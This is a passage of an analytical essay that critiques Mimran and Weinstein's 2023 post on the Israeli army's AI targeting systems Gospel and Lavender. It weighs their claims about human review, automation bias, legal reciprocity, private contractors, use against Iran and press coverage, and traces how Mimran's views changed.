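Mimran and Dahan call the +972 account alarming if accurate, but argue that it describes only a very preliminary step, so the 20 seconds would cover only the first check. They write that after an intelligence officer chooses a target, the file goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise it and sometimes reject it. By their account, Lavender is used only for intelligence gathering, and lawyers later check the attack for distinction and proportionality.

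If the target room works as they describe, this is a good reply. Abraham's account does include a later step, since B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. But that examination was about who else would die, not whether the man was a militant. The dispute is over whether anyone after the first officer used fresh evidence to check again that he was. Mimran and Dahan say that the later stages also verify factual assertions, but they rely on what they call the IDF's formal stance and describe no actual case.

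A second check adds much less if it uses the same information as the first. If two independent checks each catch half the errors they see, 25 of 100 wrong names remain. But if both checks rely on the same record of who owns a phone, the second may catch nothing the first missed, leaving 50. Legal review is particularly prone to this problem because the lawyers see only the file.

The numbers also make the defence harder to accept. Reviewing 37,000 names in one room, at ten minutes each, would take about 6,200 hours, or 257 days without a break. Several rooms could share the work, and many names may never have come up for attack, so the defence could still be true. But Mimran and Dahan don't say how many files the rooms handled or how many they rejected.

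### Speed and the duty to verify

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, threatens every check in this chain. Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues accept that it is hard to avoid in heavy fighting, even though a commander is free to disregard the Gospel. The accounts of Lavender from Abraham's sources show how the bias could develop without anyone being lazy. B. said he handled dozens of names a day, and that the brief check became the protocol after people realised the system was usually right. If the machine is 90 per cent accurate, an officer who approves 40 names without reading them will be right about 36 times and wrong about four. Careful checking soon feels like wasted effort because it mostly confirms the machine's suggestions.

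Pressure from superiors makes this worse. B. recalled them shouting for more targets. Klonowska argues that the speed and volume of recommendations make people feel they should not ignore them. Elliott, one of the experts in Klonowska's survey, found it implausible that officers could make dispassionate legal judgements at that pace amid national trauma. Hinds and Stewart recommended "tactical patience" and warned that when one algorithm feeds another, a small early error can grow at each step.

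Bo and Dorsey, also in the survey, argue that nobody can fulfil the duty to take precautions without time to examine the target in depth, whether or not AI is involved. The duty requires only feasible checks, and a crew under rocket fire may have only seconds. But Abraham's sources describe planned attacks on men at home, often at night, after software had signalled that they had arrived. An army that can wait for a man to come home can usually check who he is in the meantime. Urgency is also a weak excuse for skipping checks on junior militants, who the sources said were not worth an expensive bomb.

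The best case for the tools is that they save analysts time on searching, which they can then spend on checking. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate, but it gave no figures. Sylvia concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, though she concedes that outsiders cannot examine the systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication that anyone corrects the model during operations. That criticism may go too far, since Yoav described such corrections in 2021, but feedback from officers who spend 20 seconds on a name would do little to improve a model.

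Israeli scholars have not settled the question. In 2026, Mimran grants that the pace of suggestions can be seen as falling short of the duty to take precautions, and again points to the IDF's procedures and the later legal checks. The IDF could support that answer without revealing any intelligence source by publishing how often analysts and target rooms reject a name that Lavender has marked. If Lavender is wrong about one name in ten and they reject one in a thousand, they are approving nearly all of its mistakes.

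## The decision to speak publicly, and how the post was received

The IDF has published no such rejection rates, but Mimran and Weinstein objected to its publicity for a different reason. They accepted that the publicity had deterrent value but doubted that this was "the right time or manner" for it, so they called the declarations premature.

Mimran and Weinstein don't say what the IDF should have waited for before speaking publicly. They most likely meant a legal review, since they spend much of the post arguing for one. But silence would not have made an unreviewed tool safer, and it would have kept outsiders, including Mimran and Weinstein, from asking about the review. Their argument supports delaying the *use* of the tools, and they come closer to saying so in the second half of the same sentence, where they ask for more prudence in deploying them.

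Openness had also helped outsiders spot a flaw in the Gospel. IDF intelligence officers had briefed Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, and his group studied the May 2021 campaign. Brumfiel (2023) reported the group's findings for the American broadcaster NPR in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*. The group noted that the Gospel had been trained on plenty of examples of targets but none that analysts had rejected, because the IDF had not collected them. A system trained this way will probably identify targets too readily. Misztal hoped that the IDF had since fixed the problem.

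Mimran and Weinstein were probably right that prestige was part of the motive. Misztal told the Washington Post, in the investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that the senior commanders wanted to talk only about "the world's first AI war". Kochavi, by then retired as chief of staff, compared the new systems to the film *The Matrix* and said that output had risen from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day.

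The deterrent value is harder to see. Hamas attacked seven months after the post appeared, though the publicity may still have deterred Hezbollah or Iran for a time. But two former senior commanders told the Post that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason why Hamas caught Israel off guard. They believed it had eroded a culture in which even junior analysts could take a warning directly to top commanders.

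### Does Israel's use justify anyone else's?

Mimran and Weinstein write that admitting the use of AI in battle "invites, and justifies" reciprocal use against Israel. As a statement of law, "justifies" is wrong. Israel's enemies may use a lawful tool whether or not Israel admits to having one like it, and Israel's use of an unlawful tool doesn't make theirs lawful, because one side's conduct does not in general release the other from the law of armed conflict. Common Article 1 commits states to respect the Geneva Conventions "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does.

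The law permits reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations, only in narrow circumstances. But using AI is not in itself a violation. A Hamas commander would be allowed to use software to pick out an Israeli artillery battery whether or not Israel used AI, and Israel's use of AI could not justify using software to pick out a school.

There is still a weaker legal argument, because customary law develops from what states do and say. In 2024, Mimran and Dahan found no customary ban on military AI, and each state that openly uses it makes such a ban less likely to form. Israel would also look foolish if it objected to an enemy using software that its own officers had praised on stage.

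"Invites" is more plausible as a political prediction, though Israel's admission can't have mattered much. The United States had already announced Project Maven, its programme for finding objects in drone footage, in 2017. Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Brumfiel that Russia and China were working on similar systems, and that such systems would inevitably spread, partly because off-the-shelf commercial software can do the job. Mimran and Weinstein's own example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies had ample reason to want such tools before any Israeli colonel spoke publicly about them. Anthony King, a professor of defence studies at Exeter, expected the war in Gaza itself to spread the technique. If he is right, other armies copy what seems to work, and the IDF could hardly have hidden a campaign of that size by disclosing less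 at a conference.

### From the IDF's suppliers to NSO

Mimran and Weinstein find it "surprising" that the IDF relies on private military companies, given the criticism of Israeli firms that sell spyware to undemocratic governments. NSO is their main example. The comparison is poor, because the NSO scandal was about exports. Foreign governments bought its Pegasus spyware, and some used it against journalists and political opponents. When the IDF buys software from an Israeli firm, Israel's own army uses it, so stricter export licences would change nothing. "Private military company" is also an odd term here, since it usually means a firm that supplies armed personnel.

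Private firms seem to have contributed less to the targeting tools than the post suggests. According to the Washington Post investigation, Unit 8200's leaders debated whether to hire companies such as Palantir, an American data-mining firm, and chose to build their own software. The IDF did come to depend on private firms for computing. An Israeli intelligence officer told Fortune (2025) that the IDF uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. Officers can then cross-check the material with the IDF's in-house targeting systems.

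In September 2025 Microsoft blocked Unit 8200 from Azure after discovering that the unit had used it for mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, as Ynetnews' *The first AI war* recounts. Here a private company restrained a state, which is nearly the reverse of the NSO problem. Israel had guarded against such restraint in Nimbus, its $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, whose clauses bar either company from ending the service because of political pressure or a change of policy. If the clauses hold, neither company could easily withdraw after discovering misuse.

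Mimran made the NSO point better in the February 2024 Articles of War article with Pacholska and colleagues. They argue that the close partnership between Israel's government, security services and private sector makes new technology hard to supervise, and they use NSO to show that the interests of these three can conflict with the state's. The argument applies to tools for domestic use as well as exports. In a note to his 2026 *JUSTICE* article, Mimran adds that in export control the state is sometimes both the regulator and the client. The same conflict arises whenever a defence ministry reviews a tool that its army badly wants.

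### Iran, the West Bank and Gaza

Mimran and Weinstein ask whether the IDF deploys its tools against a "tech-savvy" opponent such as Iran or as part of managing the West Bank. In March 2023, the best-documented use was in Gaza. Colonel Yoav had just described using his tool there, which the post does not mention.

They say the context matters because it affects how people perceive the tools. It also affects which legal rules apply. In the West Bank, which Israel occupies, much of what soldiers do is closer to policing, and police may normally kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. A high score on a list of suspected militants might help justify an attack in a war if the other evidence held up, but in a police operation it would at most be a reason to investigate or arrest someone.

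In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the IDF was using one AI system to select targets for air strikes and another, Fire Factory, to plan the raids, "as tensions escalate in the occupied territories and with arch-rival Iran" (Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) carries the opening of the report). Ynetnews, in *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report*, understood this to include logistical preparations for a strike on Iran, and added that the IDF would not respond to criticism of its use of facial recognition on Palestinians at West Bank checkpoints. The Jerusalem Post mentioned that month's drone strikes in Jenin, a West Bank city, while discussing the precision of AI, but did not say that AI had chosen any of the targets.

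By 2026 the IDF was openly using AI against Iran. It had set up a dedicated AI division in December 2025, drawing on lessons from its first direct war with Iran that June. The division, called Bina, merged several existing units. During the next war, Operation Roaring Lion in 2026, a senior military official listed its work for Israeli reporters, and Calcalist's *From drones to warnings* gives the details:

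- Mission-planning tools helped to coordinate hundreds of operations at once.
- A system called Rom used radar and other sensors to detect hostile drones and alert forces in the field.
- A platform called National Message identified missile launches and predicted where debris from interceptions would fall, so that the authorities could warn only the people at risk.

The division also supplied systems for the fighting against Hezbollah in Lebanon. The official said that the IDF does not let AI make autonomous decisions, particularly about life and death, but did not mention software that recommends targets.

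The evidence that the IDF used the Gospel and Lavender in Iran is thin. Ynetnews attributes the claim only to "foreign reports". It also says the Gospel recommends nuclear sites and Revolutionary Guard headquarters, citing +972's investigation of the system, but that investigation was about Gaza, which has neither. Ynetnews is more specific about how Israel tracked Iran's leaders. Citing the Financial Times, it reports that Israel hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and used algorithms to follow senior officials' bodyguards to the house where Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. If this is true, Iran's technology made the country easier to watch, and a "tech-savvy" opponent is not necessarily better protected against these tools.

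### What the press and scholars took from the post

Fox News reported on the post in April 2023, alongside an interview with Colonel Uri, who headed the IDF's data and AI department. Its reporters wrote that Mimran and Weinstein had labelled "the rush to embrace AI" premature. The two lawyers had applied that word to the IDF's *declarations*. The mistake is understandable, because later in the same sentence they asked for more prudence in deployment, but it presents them as opponents of the technology when they wanted a review.

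In its summary, Fox also reported a concern that the IDF's private partners might abuse the tools, whereas the post describes abuse by the foreign buyers of Israeli spyware. Fox changed Mimran and Weinstein's warning about use "against Israel" to one about "enemy groups" and Israeli citizens. It left out both the legal review, which was the post's main subject, and the closing praise for keeping a human in the loop.

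That last omission suggested a disagreement that hardly existed. Fox presented Uri's remark "We are not looking to replace people" as part of his response to the researchers' concerns, but Mimran and Weinstein had praised the IDF for exactly that. Fox also said he acknowledged their concerns as part of a "huge challenge", although in the quotation he seems to be talking about changing a large organisation. Fox News' *AI revolutionized the battlefield in 2023 as Israel, China lead development* (2023), a look back at military AI published that December, reused Uri's and Yoav's quotations but left out the two lawyers.

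Journalists then turned to Mimran, beginning with Bloomberg in July 2023. They mostly wanted a former insider to explain how targeting works. He told Brumfiel in December 2023 that the Gospel "imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do". By his estimate, 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times as fast.

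In *Targeting Tomorrow*, a later interview published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications, he said that 20 to 30 officers would need about 300 days to produce 200 targets, which the Gospel could provide in a week to ten days. By those figures, the Gospel is only 30 to 43 times as fast. Both ratios are based on rough estimates from memory, not measurements.

In December 2024, The Washington Post quoted Mimran as saying that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level terrorist. The reporters compared this with soldiers' testimony, collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, that the figure in the Gaza war was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. Because the 2014 figure came from a former IDF legal adviser, the comparison was more damaging than anything in the 2023 post. But it concerns how many civilian deaths commanders were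 willing to accept, and they could have raised that number without any AI.

Scholars seem to have made little use of the post. Klonowska's Lieber Institute survey of expert responses discusses Mimran's two articles from 2024 and his remark to NPR that people under pressure tend to accept the machine's advice, but it does not discuss the post. Branka, in The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024), likewise draws on the February 2024 article. The clearest scholarly citation of the post by title is Mimran's own, in the *JUSTICE* article.

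He cites it there in a 2026 footnote to support the statement that IDF commanders "remain the ultimate decision-making authority" in targeting. The post is weak support for such a definite claim, because Mimran and Weinstein did not mention commanders and wrote only that "it seems" the IDF "seeks to use" tools that complement human decisions. The IDF's published procedures, which Mimran also cites, would have been a better source.

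### How Mimran's emphasis changed

Mimran and his co-authors wrote in March 2023 that there is "room for prudence" in deploying new military capabilities, and he repeated the sentence almost unchanged in both 2024 articles and again in 2026. He also kept asking for a legal review and for a human to be involved in the decision.

Mimran's attitude to the IDF's critics became much firmer. In the February 2024 Articles of War article, written four months into the war, he and his three co-authors begin by rejecting reports of an AI-driven "mass assassination" factory. They argue that such commentary misunderstands both how militaries function and what AI can do. This is fair to the extent that the reports blamed software for officers' decisions. They also call it "disconnected from reality" to glorify human attributes in contrast to demonised machines, which is a less favourable view of human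 judgement than the one at the end of the 2023 post.

Two months later, in the article that defended the IDF against the reports about Lavender, Mimran and Dahan called Israel "unique in its willingness to openly discuss" its use of AI. This is an exaggeration, given Project Maven, and is hard to reconcile with Mimran's complaint in 2023 that this openness was premature. He now treated it almost as a credit to Israel, and no longer warned that it would justify AI attacks on Israel.

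He was most favourable to the tools in the AFCEA interview. He said human teams use up their best targets in the first three or four weeks of a war and then settle for weaker intelligence, whereas the Gospel's first target and its 200th are "essentially of the same level of quality". That would be a real advantage, but he offered no data to support it. If the Gospel ranks its suggestions as Yoav's tool did, the 200th should rest on weaker evidence than the first. Even in that interview, he asked whether the programmer or the person who relied on the system would be to blame for a mistake, and he warned that officers may come to feel they must explain any decision *not* to follow it.

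By 2026 he was citing the IDF's own procedures to answer many of the questions the post had raised. He describes Lavender in the IDF's words, as a database, and writes that AI "does not alter the foundational principles" by which the IDF operates. Some of this change is reasonable, because by then he had more than a few interviews to go on, as the IDF had published much more about its rules. But he seldom asks whether officers followed those rules.

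In the same article he writes that "we need to be open and transparent about the risks and challenges" of military AI. This is consistent with the 2023 post if its real objection was to advertising what the tools could do before anyone had examined what could go wrong. Mimran and Weinstein would have had a stronger case if they had asked the IDF to say more.
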